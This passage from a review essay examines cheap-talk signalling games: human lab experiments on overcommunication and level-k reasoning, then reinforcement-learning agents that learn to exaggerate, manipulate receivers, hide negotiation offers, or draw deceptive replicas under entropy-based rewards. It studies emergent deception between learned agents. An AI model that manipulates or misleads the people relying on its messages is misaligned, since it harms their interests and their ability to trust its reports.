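Receivers discounted the high messages, but not by enough. Over all 580 rounds, their actions averaged 5.6 and the secret numbers averaged 4.9, so senders did fool them on average. Receivers earned 65.8 points a round, less than the expected 71.6 from choosing 5 every time. Senders earned 36.9, compared with 29.5 under babbling, so their messages count as manipulation when measured against silence.

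The harm to receivers is a fragile result, however. In two variations that Cai and Wang ran with less steeply rising penalties for error, receivers at a bias of 4 earned about what babbling would have given them (80.5 points against 79.7, and 86.5 against 86.0), even though the extra truth and trust appeared again in both.

The messages contained useful information for a receiver who knew how much to discount them, so receivers should not have ignored them. For a session of 31 rounds with a bias of 4, Cai and Wang calculated that a receiver would have earned 58.2 points a round by believing every message, 71.6 by ignoring them all, and 76.6 by responding optimally to what senders actually did.

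One possible explanation for overcommunication is that people defer to anyone who seems to be an expert. Cai and Wang tested this by making senders less expert, replacing their clue with a random number one time in ten, but people communicated much as before. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication in Taiwan, so the pattern isn't confined to Californian students.

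The effect of experience is less clear. Cai and Wang saw no trend towards equilibrium over their 31 rounds. They contrast this with an experiment by Andreas Blume and colleagues, in which people played 60 rounds, met the same opponents repeatedly and saw a summary of how other pairs had played. Over time, senders revealed less and receivers became less gullible. In Minozzi and Woon (2016), *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, two senders with private biases addressed the same receiver, and exaggeration grew until communication broke down. That game also added competition and hidden motives, so experience may not be the only cause. Still, I expect experiments with beginners to overstate how much information practised players convey.

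### Reasoning that stops early

Crawford attributes overcommunication to people who think only a few steps ahead. In a level-k model, reasoning starts from the literal meaning of the message. A level-1 sender assumes that the receiver will believe the message, so it adds b to the truth. A level-1 receiver expects this and subtracts b. A level-2 sender expects the subtraction and adds 2b, and a level-2 receiver subtracts 2b. Each player responds sensibly to its beliefs about the other, but those beliefs may be wrong. Equilibrium reasoning would continue until the literal meaning no longer mattered, but when people stop after one or two steps, their messages still convey some of the truth.

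In Cai and Wang's game with a bias of 4, a level-1 sender reports 1 as 5, 3 as 7 and everything else as 9, while a level-2 sender always reports 9. Cai and Wang assigned each of the 32 people in the long session to a type if at least 60% of their choices fitted it. As senders, 2 people told the truth, 8 behaved like level 1, 10 behaved like level 2, and 4 came close to the best response to actual receivers. The other 8 fitted no type. Truthful senders could expect 22.8 points a round, compared with 50.3 for the best response.

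Random error is another possible explanation. In a quantal response equilibrium, players have correct beliefs about each other but sometimes choose badly, and they make a mistake less often when it would lose them more. Cai and Wang found that this model also produces correlations close to the real ones. But it predicts that senders earn 23.5 points a round, when they actually earned 37.4. A mixture of level-k types predicts 35.8. This favours mistaken beliefs as the explanation, because senders can profit from a receiver who misjudges them. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the mixture required an assumption about the people who fitted no type, and a different assumption matched the data less well.

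Crawford describes a similar experiment by Joseph Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer, with five states and biases of 0, 1 and 2. With no bias, senders told the truth and receivers believed them. With a bias of 1 or 2, senders exaggerated in the direction that would help them if the receiver believed them, and receivers chose higher actions than the messages justified.

Limited reasoners can also make it possible to deceive someone who reasons well. Crawford's example is the D-Day invasion of 1944. The Allies first placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest a landing at Calais. The Germans concentrated too much of their defence there, and the Allies landed in Normandy. If the two sides' interests were fully opposed, equilibrium theory implies that the Germans should have ignored a signal that was so easy to fake. It is also puzzling that the Allies didn't feint at Normandy and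 invade at Calais, the more valuable target.

Crawford's model, which he admits simplifies the history, mixes level-k players, who follow simple rules, with sophisticated players, who know the proportions of each kind. A sophisticated receiver can't tell which kind of sender it faces, so it treats the message as evidence. If most senders are level-k, the receiver does best to respond to their rules. A rare sophisticated sender can exploit that response, so the receiver can lose even though its reasoning was sound. If sophisticated players are common, this deception no longer works, and messages don't affect the outcome. The model also has no sensible equilibrium in which a sophisticated sender tries for the better prize, which fits the Allies' choice of Normandy.

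Even a true signal can deceive someone who stops reasoning one step too early. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the general Kongming lights campfires along the road where he is waiting in ambush. His fleeing enemy, Cao Cao, assumes the fires are a bluff, takes that road and is caught.

Receivers can also make mistakes by not asking why someone is making them an offer. Crawford describes a betting experiment by Isabelle Brocas and colleagues with three equally likely states. Player 1 learns only whether the state is C, and player 2 learns only whether it is A. Each player gets 10 unless both agree to bet, in which case the payoffs are as follows.

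| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 30 | 5 |

If player 1 knows only that the state is A or B, betting seems to be worth 15 on average. But player 2 will refuse in state A, so a bet can go ahead only in B, where player 1 gets 5. Player 2 faces a similar problem. When player 2 knows only that the state is B or C, betting seems to be worth 17.5 on average, but once player 1 has learned to refuse in A and B, a bet can go ahead only in C, where player 2 gets 5. No bet should take place, yet half of the subjects chose to bet. Level-1 players ignore what the other player's willingness to bet signals about the state.

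### Reluctance to lie

All these models assume that lying itself doesn't bother the liar, but some people dislike doing it. Uri Gneezy varied the consequences of a lie for both sides in a 2005 experiment. According to Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in *Deception*, his subjects deceived mainly when they stood to gain a lot or when the lie cost the other person little. Battigalli and colleagues propose that guilt explains this pattern, meaning roughly the discomfort of letting someone down relative to what that person expected. A fixed dislike of lying can't explain it, because that dislike would be the same however much the victim lost. They also reject the idea that people care only about how the money is divided. They add that in many other situations people lie without any discomfort.

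Guilt could explain why Cai and Wang's senders were more truthful than the theory predicts, but not why receivers at a bias of 4 trusted the messages more than even these relatively honest senders warranted. Explaining that still requires limited reasoning or something like it.

### Strategies that never settle

Equilibrium analysis also leaves out what happens while strategies are still changing, and this can matter even when interests are completely opposed. As Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues explain in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, Elliott Wagner studied a zero-sum signalling game with one large population of senders and another of receivers. Each strategy's share of its population follows a standard model of evolution, the replicator equation:

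rate of change of share = share × (strategy's payoff − population's average payoff)

Signals are uninformative in every equilibrium, but the populations may never reach one. Their strategies can keep changing chaotically, and while they do, the signals carry information in amounts that rise and fall.

The seller who gains what the buyer loses shows how such a chase can work. Suppose most sellers call bad items "good" and good items "bad". Buyers who reverse the messages profit and become more common. Truthful sellers can then sell bad items to these buyers, who read "bad" as "good", so truthful sellers spread. Buyers who take words literally spread next. Each code carries information until the other side has learned to exploit it. Neither side can rely on its gains, because each success makes the other side's countermeasure more profitable.

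Small populations can depart from equilibrium in a more helpful way. Huttegger and colleagues describe a game in which the state is high with probability 0.4 and low otherwise. The receiver gets 1 for matching its action to the state and 0 otherwise. In the high state the sender gets the same payoffs as the receiver, but in the low state it gets 1 from the high action and 0.8 from the low one. With free signals, the only equilibria are uninformative, and the receiver always chooses the low action. The sender then averages 0.48 and the receiver 0.6. Honest signalling would give them averages of 0.88 and 1, but a sender could average 1 by always signalling the high state to a trusting receiver.

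In the simulated population, each individual plays both roles against everyone else. Individuals die at random, one at a time, and each replacement usually copies a strategy that has done well. When new strategies appear rarely, the population spends 57% of its time signalling perfectly and 19% in equilibrium. Both roles gain a lot from moving from silence to honesty. Moving from honesty to cheating gains the sender only another 0.12, so cheats take over less readily. Honesty's advantage shrinks as the population grows, because chance matters less.

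Conflict still makes communication harder in most of these models. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, varied the degree of common interest and found that it strongly predicted how much information passed between sender and receiver. They also found rare cases in which much information passed despite almost no common interest.

An equilibrium is an unreliable forecast of what learners will do. Garrido-Merchán points out that a learner can treat the other agent as part of a fixed environment only while that agent's behaviour stays the same, which it doesn't when both are learning. Theorems also rule out any general guarantee that agents will reach an equilibrium if each adjusts without using the other's payoffs. When a game has several equilibria, noisy learners may settle on a safer one that gives them both lower payoffs. In the example with b = 0.1,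 the formula shows that babbling and a two-range code are both possible, but not which of them learners will find, how long they will take or who will gain in the meantime. They may find neither, since Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, show that a biased sender using one common learning rule never settles on a stable code.

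## Experiments with reinforcement learners at graded levels of conflict

Early experiments seemed to show that reinforcement learners would not learn to communicate unless they shared their rewards. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of neural networks to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had a private value from 0 to 10 for a unit of each item. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's last proposal. Both got nothing if time ran out or if they agreed on a division that required more items than the pool held.

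In one of their games, the two agents' interests partly overlapped. The pool held 5 peppers, 5 cherries and 1 strawberry. Agent A valued each pepper at 8, each cherry at 7 and the strawberry at 1, while agent B valued them at 8, 3 and 2. B made the last offer, asking for 4 peppers and 1 cherry and leaving the rest to A. That division is worth 35 to B and 37 to A. Their total of 72 is close to the maximum of 77, which requires every item to go to an agent that values it most. The agents competed for the peppers, but both could gain if A gave up peppers in exchange for most of the cherries.

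In that game the agents could see each other's proposals. In other versions the proposals were hidden, and the agents could either send strings of arbitrary, non-binding symbols or not communicate. Hidden proposals still counted, so an agent could accept an offer it had not seen. Selfish agents obtained 77% of the maximum joint reward with no channel and 75% with the symbols, and most of their messages repeated a single symbol. When each agent's reward was the sum of both payoffs, pairs obtained 95% with no channel and 99% with the symbols.

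Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge. They suspected that one-shot play contributed, since an agent could not punish a lie in a later game. They also cited Crawford and Sobel's theory as a reason to expect no communication once interests diverge. But that theory predicts that messages become coarser as conflict grows, and that communication stops only beyond a threshold. An experiment with one kind of conflict can't show whether communication fails whenever interests diverge or only past that threshold.

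### Messages that nobody uses

It is also possible to see communication where there is none. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, gave two agents a new random payoff table each round. Both agents saw the payoffs, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. Their interests overlapped only in part. After training, an agent's message helped to predict its own next action, as if it were announcing its plans. The researchers measured this link by "speaker consistency", the mutual information between an agent's message m and its action a:

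SC = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

They then trained new agents, replacing every message with a random one before it arrived. The messages agents sent could no longer affect anything, yet speaker consistency barely changed.

| Training method | 2×2 payoffs | 4×4 payoffs | 8×8 payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Messages scrambled | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output never trained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
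| Separate network for messages | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The bottom two rows suggest why messages and actions were linked. Each agent used the same internal layers to choose both. Training made those layers represent situations differently when they called for different actions, so even an untrained message output varied with the action. When messages and actions were chosen by separate networks, the link almost disappeared.

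Lowe and colleagues therefore distinguish positive signalling from positive listening, and test listening by intervention. Their measure, the causal influence of communication, also uses mutual information, but between one agent's message and the other agent's action. The experimenter holds a game fixed, substitutes each possible message in turn and records how the receiver's action probabilities change. The measure was within 2% of its minimum in 89% of the 2×2 games and 99.9% of the 8×8 games, so the messages in those games had almost no influence. Receivers had little reason to listen, because they could already predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoff tables.

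The relation between messages and replies has to be calculated separately for each game. Suppose a sender always announces its action truthfully and a receiver always plays the best reply. If the best reply to "left" is "left" in half the games and "right" in the other half, averaging over all games makes the replies look unrelated to the messages, even though the receiver relies on the message every time.

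A message's causal influence shows that the receiver responds to it, but not which agent benefits. This hardly matters when agents share their rewards, because any message that improves behaviour helps both, but otherwise a channel with a great deal of influence may benefit only one of them.

### Seven levels of conflict on a circle

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) tests whether conflict itself prevents communication by varying the conflict between two agents and keeping the rest of the game the same. Each agent has a target on a circle. The receiver's target is always b degrees round from the sender's, and b sets the level of conflict. The sender sees its own target, a random angle, and sends a message. The receiver sees only the message and picks a point on the circle. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target.

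If the message is uninformative, the receiver's point is on average 90° from each target, so the average losses add up to 180°. A lower average total shows that the message conveyed information. The total is lowest when the receiver picks a point on the shorter arc between the targets, where it equals b, the angle between them. At b = 0° the agents want the same thing. At b = 180° the targets are opposite each other, so whenever one agent gains a degree the other loses one, and the total is 180° whatever they do.

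The agents were small neural networks with separate rewards. The sender chose each message from a vocabulary of 64 to 256 symbols. The researchers tested seven levels of conflict, 30° apart. For each level, they tried 100 random combinations of training settings and reported the one with the lowest total loss, averaged over five runs.

Selfish agents learned to communicate under partial conflict, with no special reward for doing so. Their total loss rose with b, and at 120° and above the information they transferred was erratic and negligible. Because the researchers picked the best of 100 settings, the results at 30° and 60° show what learners can achieve, not what they usually achieve. This selection also makes the failure at 120° more convincing, since even the best setting produced almost no communication there.

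The decline fits Crawford and Sobel's theory only loosely, because the equilibria are different, although Noukhovitch and colleagues regard it as a confirmation. On a line, each range is 4b wider than the one below it, but widths can't keep increasing all the way round a circle, because the last range borders the first. So no code made up of ranges can be an equilibrium at any conflict strictly between 0° and 180°. This is consistent with the training results, in which the agents' policies generally kept changing while their losses stayed low.

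### High scores that hide exploitation

In the next experiment, the sender transmitted a number instead of a symbol. Its network output the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and the message was drawn at random from that distribution. Judged by total loss, these agents communicated better than the earlier ones at every level of conflict. But when b was 120° or 150°, the receiver hit its own target almost exactly, while the sender's loss was close to b, more than the 90° it would have lost without communication.

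Total loss can't detect this, as the possible outcomes at b = 120° show.

| Outcome at b = 120° | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 90° | 90° | 180 | 16,200 |
| Receiver hits its own target | 0° | 120° | 120 | 14,400 |
| Receiver picks the midpoint | 60° | 60° | 120 | 7,200 |

The sum of the two agents' losses is the same for an even compromise as for complete exploitation of the sender. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore count information transfer as communication only if both agents benefit, and as manipulation if one dominates the other. To benefit, each agent must lose less than the 90° it would lose under silence, the main baseline. They also compare each loss with b, the sender's loss when the receiver reads the sender perfectly. At b = 60°, a perfectly read sender does better than under silence but still bears the entire loss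 from the disagreement. Perfect reading makes the sender worse off than silence only when b exceeds 90°.

For choosing between training settings, Noukhovitch and colleagues recommend adding the squares of the two losses rather than the losses themselves. Squaring penalises an uneven split, so the midpoint scores best. But at 120° in the table, the exploited outcome has a lower sum of squares than silence, so choosing by this score alone would still favour manipulation over no communication. They call the measure a heuristic and advise checking each agent's loss separately.

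In a further test of numerical messages, reported in their appendix, Noukhovitch and colleagues had the sender's network set the logarithm of the variance instead of the variance itself. Far fewer runs showed manipulation, and at 120° the two sides' losses were fairly even, although the payoffs and the channel had not changed. The researchers suggest that the original senders did badly because they were hard to train, which would explain why those senders kept sending readable messages when random ones would have limited their loss to 90°. Manipulation also appeared in some runs with symbols at 120° and 150°. Numerical messages were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for exploitation, and a difference in how well the two sides learn can produce it.

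### A negotiator that hides its offers

Noukhovitch and colleagues also returned to the negotiation game to see why free symbols had failed there. In their version with no communication channel, the agent that moved first took most of the value, and adding the symbols changed nothing. Cao and colleagues had found a more even split with symbols, but Noukhovitch's team could not reproduce it despite several weeks of work and help from Cao's team.

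In case the symbols had been too hard to learn, the researchers replaced them with a mask that let each agent reveal or hide each of the three numbers in its current proposal. An agent now needed to learn only three yes-or-no choices to make itself understood. The second agent tended to reveal its proposals, but the first hid everything, and the rewards stayed the same.

The first agent dominated when neither side could see the other's offers, and its share fell when both could. Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that it had learned not to communicate, whereas Cao and colleagues had seen agents failing to learn. If one agent prefers silence to any exchange of information, the channel is likely to go unused.

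They then changed the game so that it ended when one agent repeated the proposal the other had just made, rather than when an agent accepted an offer by sending a termination signal. Without a channel, both agents now did badly because it was difficult to match a proposal they could not see. Both did better with the free symbols, although their rewards fluctuated and stayed well below the maximum.

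This result supports the view that agents talk only when both sides can gain, but it doesn't show that this was the cause. The new rule removed the first agent's advantage, and it also made any agreement harder to reach without information. Agents may have begun to talk because they needed to coordinate, not because their claims on the items conflicted any less.

### A sender that never stops exaggerating

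Negotiation and the circle game leave open how learners compare with the best equilibrium, because nobody had worked out that benchmark for either. Calvano and colleagues used a version of Crawford and Sobel's own game in which the state takes one of 21 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. Their sender learns by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps an estimate Q(x, m) of what each message m earns in each state x. After sending m in state x and earning u, it updates that estimate:

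new Q(x, m) = (1 − α) × old Q(x, m) + α × u

Here α is the learning rate, set to 0.05 in the simulations. The sender picks messages with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the temperature τ controls how often it tries messages that look worse. The temperature falls during training, but the sender always keeps experimenting a little. The receiver doesn't learn, but it knows the sender's current policy and always chooses the average of the states in which the sender uses the message.

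With b = 0, babbling falls apart. Suppose that by chance the sender uses one message slightly more often in state 0.8 than elsewhere. The receiver's action after that message moves slightly towards 0.8, so the message earns more in state 0.8, and the sender uses it there more often still. Calvano and colleagues prove that any policy on which the sender settles must meet three conditions when experimentation is rare:

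- The states that share a message are next to each other.
- The middle state has messages of its own.
- Neighbouring groups of states differ in size by at most one.

These conditions limit how vague the sender's messages can remain. In the worst case with 21 states, the middle state forms its own group, and the ten states on either side form groups of 1, 2, 3 and 4, with the largest groups at the ends. The messages then remove 98% of the squared error that the receiver would make without them. In 1,000 simulations that started from babbling, the lowest reduction was exactly this 98%. With more states, the guaranteed reduction approaches 100%.

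However, the sender never became completely honest in these runs, even when it started that way. Because any message might be exploratory, the receiver chooses an action slightly closer to the middle than the message implies. The sender then gains by exaggerating extreme states, and neighbouring states end up sharing messages. But when the temperature fell very slowly, the sender nearly always learned to reveal everything.

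When the conflict b exceeds 0.025, half the distance between neighbouring states, no equilibrium of the game is stable under this kind of learning. For example, the two-range equilibrium at b = 0.1 needs only two messages, so the sender uses the other 19 only as random experiments. The receiver learns nothing from these spare messages and responds with 0.5. A sender in state 0.4 wants 0.5, but its usual message prompts an action of about 0.65. It therefore switches to a spare message, and the equilibrium starts to break down. Calvano and colleagues show that spreading the spare messages evenly over the existing ranges is unstable too.

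In the simulations, at b = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the sender's code kept cycling in a way that the researchers compare to an escalator. The highest states shared one or more stable messages. Below them, each message nearly identified a single state, but the sender in each state gained by using the message for a higher one. The receiver adjusted, and the sender switched to a higher state's message again. Eventually the sender stopped using the message that had once signaled the lowest state. The receiver then responded to that message with an action near 0.5. This made the message attractive in states near the middle, so the sender started using it there.

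This endless exaggeration conveyed more information than any fixed code that could be an equilibrium. At both biases, the sender and the receiver earned more on average than in the best static equilibrium. Both gained, even though the sender was trying to mislead, because the receiver's errors cancel out on average, as they do in equilibrium. The sender's expected loss is therefore always the receiver's expected loss plus b², so any gain in precision benefits both equally.

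For the same reason, this experiment can't produce lasting exploitation. A receiver that knows the sender's policy at every moment never does worse on average than it would by ignoring the messages, and the sender's average payoff rises and falls with the receiver's. The experiment therefore passes the both-sides-benefit test by assumption. Calvano and colleagues prove that their results extend to a receiver that learns faster than the sender. They conjecture that a slower receiver would make the messages less informative, and that the cycles might then collapse into babbling.

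Reducing experimentation slowly also had different effects depending on whether interests matched. It led to full honesty when they did, but lowered the sender's payoff when there was a bias. A designer who doesn't know whether the algorithm's interests conflict with its users' therefore can't choose a speed that is best in both cases.

Learning can also cycle without settling in games that don't involve communication. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1964 that players who keep responding to each other's past choices can cycle forever instead of reaching an equilibrium, as *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) recounts. The cycle here is unusual because both players benefit from it.

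### When both sides learn

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) reached a different result with a receiver that also had to learn from experience. Their game had 6 states, 6 messages and 11 actions, and both agents used the same simple update rule at the same speed. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5.

Here the agents settled, nearly always on or very close to an equilibrium. The mutual information between state and message fell steadily as the bias grew. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the agents reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. They tended to reach the less informative one when the sender was almost indifferent between the two. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium.

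The agents did less well where theory allows complete honesty. The states are 0.2 apart, so honesty is an equilibrium for any bias up to 0.1, but the agents reached it only when the bias was almost zero. At a bias of about 0.05, they were already using the code that in theory is the best available only above 0.1. As bias grows, learners may therefore stop reaching an equilibrium that benefits both sides well before it ceases to exist.

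Differences in design probably explain most of the disagreement with Calvano and colleagues. Condorelli and Furlan let experimentation die out completely, and ended a simulation once both policies had almost stopped changing for 10,000 rounds. Agents that no longer experiment can't discover a better message, so they can settle on policies that further experimentation would disrupt. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver also keeps whatever response it last found best for a message that has fallen out of use, and that response may not tempt the sender to use the message again. In Calvano and colleagues' model, the receiver returns to the middle action, which always tempts the sender in some state. Whether conflict produces a fixed or a changing language therefore depends on how the agents learn as well as on their payoffs.

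Exploration had a more favourable effect when both sides were learning, as longer experimentation brought the results closer to the best equilibrium.

A learning receiver can also lose. When Condorelli and Furlan repeated their experiment with high states less likely than low ones, the receiver earned less than it would have under babbling, while the sender earned more. By the both-sides-benefit test, the sender manipulated the receiver, the reverse of what happened on the circle. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, though they suspect that the receiver sometimes had several equally good actions to choose from. The result didn't appear in their other variants, including one in which high states were more likely, so the experiments show that such losses are possible but not when to expect them.

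Condorelli and Furlan suggest that simple learners match human behaviour better than equilibrium theory does, because people also communicate slightly less than the best equilibrium allows. That is hard to reconcile with the behaviour of Cai and Wang's students, who overcommunicated at every bias above 1. Calvano's sender seems closer to human behaviour on this point, although because of constant adjustment and not limited reasoning.

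### How far the small games reach

In all these experiments, the sender's only advantage is private knowledge of an angle, a number or a set of values. In the circle game and both versions of Crawford and Sobel's game, the conflict has the same size and direction every time, so a receiver can learn to correct for the sender's bias without knowing what the sender wants. Senders whose aims differ or change would be harder to correct for, because the same message could then call for different corrections.

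Condorelli and Furlan also gave their agents no memory of earlier rounds, so that each pair would behave like strangers from a large population. This rules out reputation and punishment, which might restrain a deceptive sender, but it also rules out longer schemes in which a sender builds trust before abusing it.

Noukhovitch and colleagues point out that an emergent code has meaning only for the agents that learned it together, so a sender can't simply be matched with a new receiver to see whether it still deceives. A measured loss depends on the pair of learners and their training history, and isn't a fixed property of either agent. The effect of a change as small as predicting a logarithm shows how much that history can matter.

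Sender and receiver must also develop a code from scratch, so they are more likely to stay silent or misunderstand each other than agents that already share a language. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) avoids this problem by using language models that write ordinary sentences as the biased sender.

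## Simulations in which senders gain from being read with confidence

In the experiments described so far, a sender earned the same reward whether the receiver was sure of its action or chose it almost at random. But an unsure receiver may not act at all, just as a buyer who half believes a seller may walk away. A sender that needs a response can therefore gain by making the receiver certain, although other senders profit from being unclear. At least one simulation includes the gain from certainty in the sender's reward.

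### Paying for certainty

In symbols, the interpretation entropy of a signal m is

H(m) = −Σ π(a | m) log₂ π(a | m)

where π(a | m) is the probability that the receiver takes action a after the signal.

Interpretation entropy is different from the entropy of the messages sent. As Lowe and colleagues point out, message entropy is low for an agent that sends the same message whatever it sees, and it leaves out the other agent's response. It therefore measures neither positive signalling nor positive listening. If a seller calls everything "good" and a buyer tosses a coin on hearing the word, the message entropy is zero but the interpretation entropy is 1 bit.

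Interpretation entropy also differs from uncertainty about the true state. In the mating game, the shared signal leaves the male with 1 bit of uncertainty, because the female is equally likely to be terrestrial or amphibious. But he goes to the beach every time, so his interpretation entropy is zero.

Suppose a sender earns 1/H(m) when the receiver takes the action the sender wants, and nothing otherwise. If the receiver has two possible actions and takes the wanted one with probability p, the sender earns p/H(m) on average.

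| Chance of the wanted action | Interpretation entropy (bits) | Worth if a success pays 1 | Worth if a success pays 1/H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 1.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 12.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 87.6 |

A signal that works nine times in ten brings one and a half times the reward of one that works six times in ten if the reward is flat, and about three times if it is the entropy reward. The entropy reward grows without limit as entropy approaches zero, so a sender that succeeds 99% of the time can multiply its reward by seven by reaching 99.9%. A programmer would probably have to cap the reward or add a constant to the entropy before dividing by it.

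At the other end of the table, the entropy reward gives senders a weaker incentive to improve than the flat reward does. A sender that raises its chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 also makes the receiver less certain, which cancels part of the gain. The entropy reward therefore most helps senders whose signals already work.

A receiver's response can have low entropy even when the receiver is wrong or doesn't do what the sender wants. If there are ten possible actions, one signal might draw the wanted action with probability 0.6 and spread the remainder evenly over the other nine. Its entropy is 2.24 bits, so it is worth 0.27. A second signal might draw the wanted action with probability 0.4 and one particular wrong action with probability 0.6. Its entropy is only 0.97 bits, so it is worth 0.41. The sender would choose the second signal, although the receiver usually misreads it.

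### The Signification Game

In *Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Proto-Writing*, Spiegel, Gelfond and Konidaris (2025) used an entropy reward in a simulation of how signalling might begin. They start from an animal that has learned to flee from a screech because screeches usually mean a predator. A rival that can screech can drive this animal away from food. The rival's screech is a replica, a signal made to resemble something the receiver already reacts to. The existing reaction gives the screech its meaning, so the two animals do not need to agree on one first.

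Their simulation, the Signification Game, normally has five agents, each with one neural network for reacting to images and another for drawing them.

1. The agents see only handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images, and earn a reward for choosing the action that matches each digit. This continues until they stop improving. The researchers compare it to animals learning when to flee and when to pursue.
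2. Drawings by other agents gradually replace some of the digits. A sender learns which action the round calls for and sets the shape of two curves. The program draws these on a canvas and adds random noise.
3. The receiver reacts to the drawing with the same network that it uses for real digits. Nothing tells it which kind of image it is looking at.
4. Both agents learn from the rewards that follow.

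When a drawing succeeds, the sender's reward is "inversely proportional" to the entropy of the receiver's action probabilities. Spiegel and colleagues give no formula, but the literal reading is 1/H(m). They reason that agents are more likely to act on what they see when they are confident about it. They expect the reward to push senders away from borderline images, where a receiver might switch from one action to another, and towards typical examples. Receivers in the simulation never hesitate, because they always pick an action at random according to their probabilities, so the entropy reward stands in for hesitation.

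In the deceptive version, senders got a reward for tricking receivers into acting, and receivers got a penalty when they reacted. Receivers became pickier about what they reacted to, and senders drew more and more convincing digits, starting with random scribbles and ending with replicas.

In the cooperative version, both sides gained from successful communication. The first drawings looked vaguely like digits, but they soon turned into abstract symbols that looked nothing like the digits they stood for. Receivers still responded to them reliably.

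In a third version, the agents played the deceptive game for 300 epochs, or rounds of training, and then began to cooperate. Their replicas gradually stopped looking like digits and became symbols too.

Spiegel and colleagues judged the likeness by eye and with an "iconicity probe", a separate classifier that they trained on real digits. Low entropy in the probe's probabilities for the ten digits means that it recognises the drawing as a particular digit. The probe's entropy does not affect any agent's reward. It is also different from the entropy that senders try to lower, and the two can move in opposite directions. As drawings turned into symbols, the probe's entropy, averaged over ten runs, rose steeply while the agents continued to understand each other. An observer who knew only real digits would have found the deceptive drawings easy to read, but not the cooperative ones.

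However, other things changed along with the switch from deception to cooperation. In the cooperative runs, communicating earned more reward than reacting to the environment, and fewer agents dealt with the environment as time went on. Receivers came to see mostly drawings, so a drawing no longer had to pass for a real digit. The simulation also penalised senders for large or curved drawings to imitate the effort of writing, and this shaped the symbols further. Shared interests allow drawings to become abstract, but the shrinking supply of real digits may explain much of the drift. A cooperative run with a constant share of real digits would help to separate the two effects.

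### Whether the entropy reward produced the replicas

Spiegel and colleagues never ran the game without the entropy reward, so nobody knows how much it contributed. A flat reward also favours drawings that the receiver recognises easily, because the sender earns the reward more often. *The Signification Game*, a project page about an earlier draft, mentions only a reward for correct classification and reports that the drawings came to look more like digits. This suggests that likeness can emerge without the entropy reward, although the page is a short summary and may have left that reward out.

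Experiments on image classifiers show that rewarding confidence does not by itself produce replicas. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images to make a trained network as confident as possible. In each generation they changed images at random and kept those that scored highest for some category. Within 50 generations they had images that looked like static but that a digit-reading network classified with at least 99.99% confidence. A method that favours regular patterns produced strokes and bars, but still nothing a person would recognise as a digit. If a sender's reward were 1/H, each of these images would bring it more than 500 per success.

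The images worked because they contained features that set one category apart from the rest, and the network could recognize a category without the whole object. One image that a network trained on photographs classified as a starfish had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water.

Receivers in the deceptive game keep learning, whereas this network was fixed. Nguyen and colleagues also tested retraining by collecting the fooling images, training a new network to put them in their own category, and evolving images against the new network. The digit-reading networks could still be fooled after many repetitions of this process.

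A receiver that learns to be unsure about fakes may do better. Springenberg (2015), in *Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Learning with Categorical Generative Adversarial Networks*, set up an explicit contest over entropy between a generator, which turns random noise into images, and a classifier, which sorts images into K categories. The classifier tries to be certain about real images and uncertain about generated ones. The generator tries to make it certain, by minimising

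average H(category | generated image) − H(category over all generated images)

The second term rewards the generator for spreading its images over all the categories, which stops it from producing a single image that the classifier always labels with high confidence. The whole expression is the negative of the mutual information between the generated images and the classifier's categories. A sender that only lowers interpretation entropy has no equivalent of the second term, so it could send the same confidently read signal every time.

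In this contest the generator learned to imitate the real data. It reproduced three simple sets of two-dimensional points and, when trained on handwritten digits, produced recognisable images. This is the closest parallel to the arms race in the Signification Game, and Spiegel and colleagues themselves mention the resemblance to adversarial networks. But Springenberg's generator has no fact to convey, and it doesn't matter which category the classifier picks. The classifier also gains directly from being unsure about fakes, whereas receivers in the Signification Game lose only if they react.

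The drawing tool may also have mattered. Spiegel's senders had two curves and a noisy canvas, which rules out most kinds of static, while Nguyen and colleagues could set every pixel. When they evolved images pixel by pixel against the network trained on photographs, its median confidence was about 22% after 20,000 generations. With the method that favours patterns, it was 88% after 5,000. So the range of signals available to a sender affects how confident it can make the receiver, as well as what its signals look like.

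The number of receivers could matter for a similar reason. Some of Nguyen's images fooled two separately trained networks, but others fooled only the one they had evolved against. A sender facing several receivers can't rely on one receiver's quirks, so it has more reason to copy the features of real digits that all of them use. Spiegel and colleagues likewise say that a larger population restrains senders, although they got similar results with up to 20 agents.

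### Why receivers keep reacting

Receivers in the deceptive game lose by reacting to drawings, yet the game does not end in babbling as the buyer's did. The buyer could ignore the seller's words without losing anything, but a receiver in the Signification Game that stopped reacting to anything resembling a 3 would lose its reward for real 3s.

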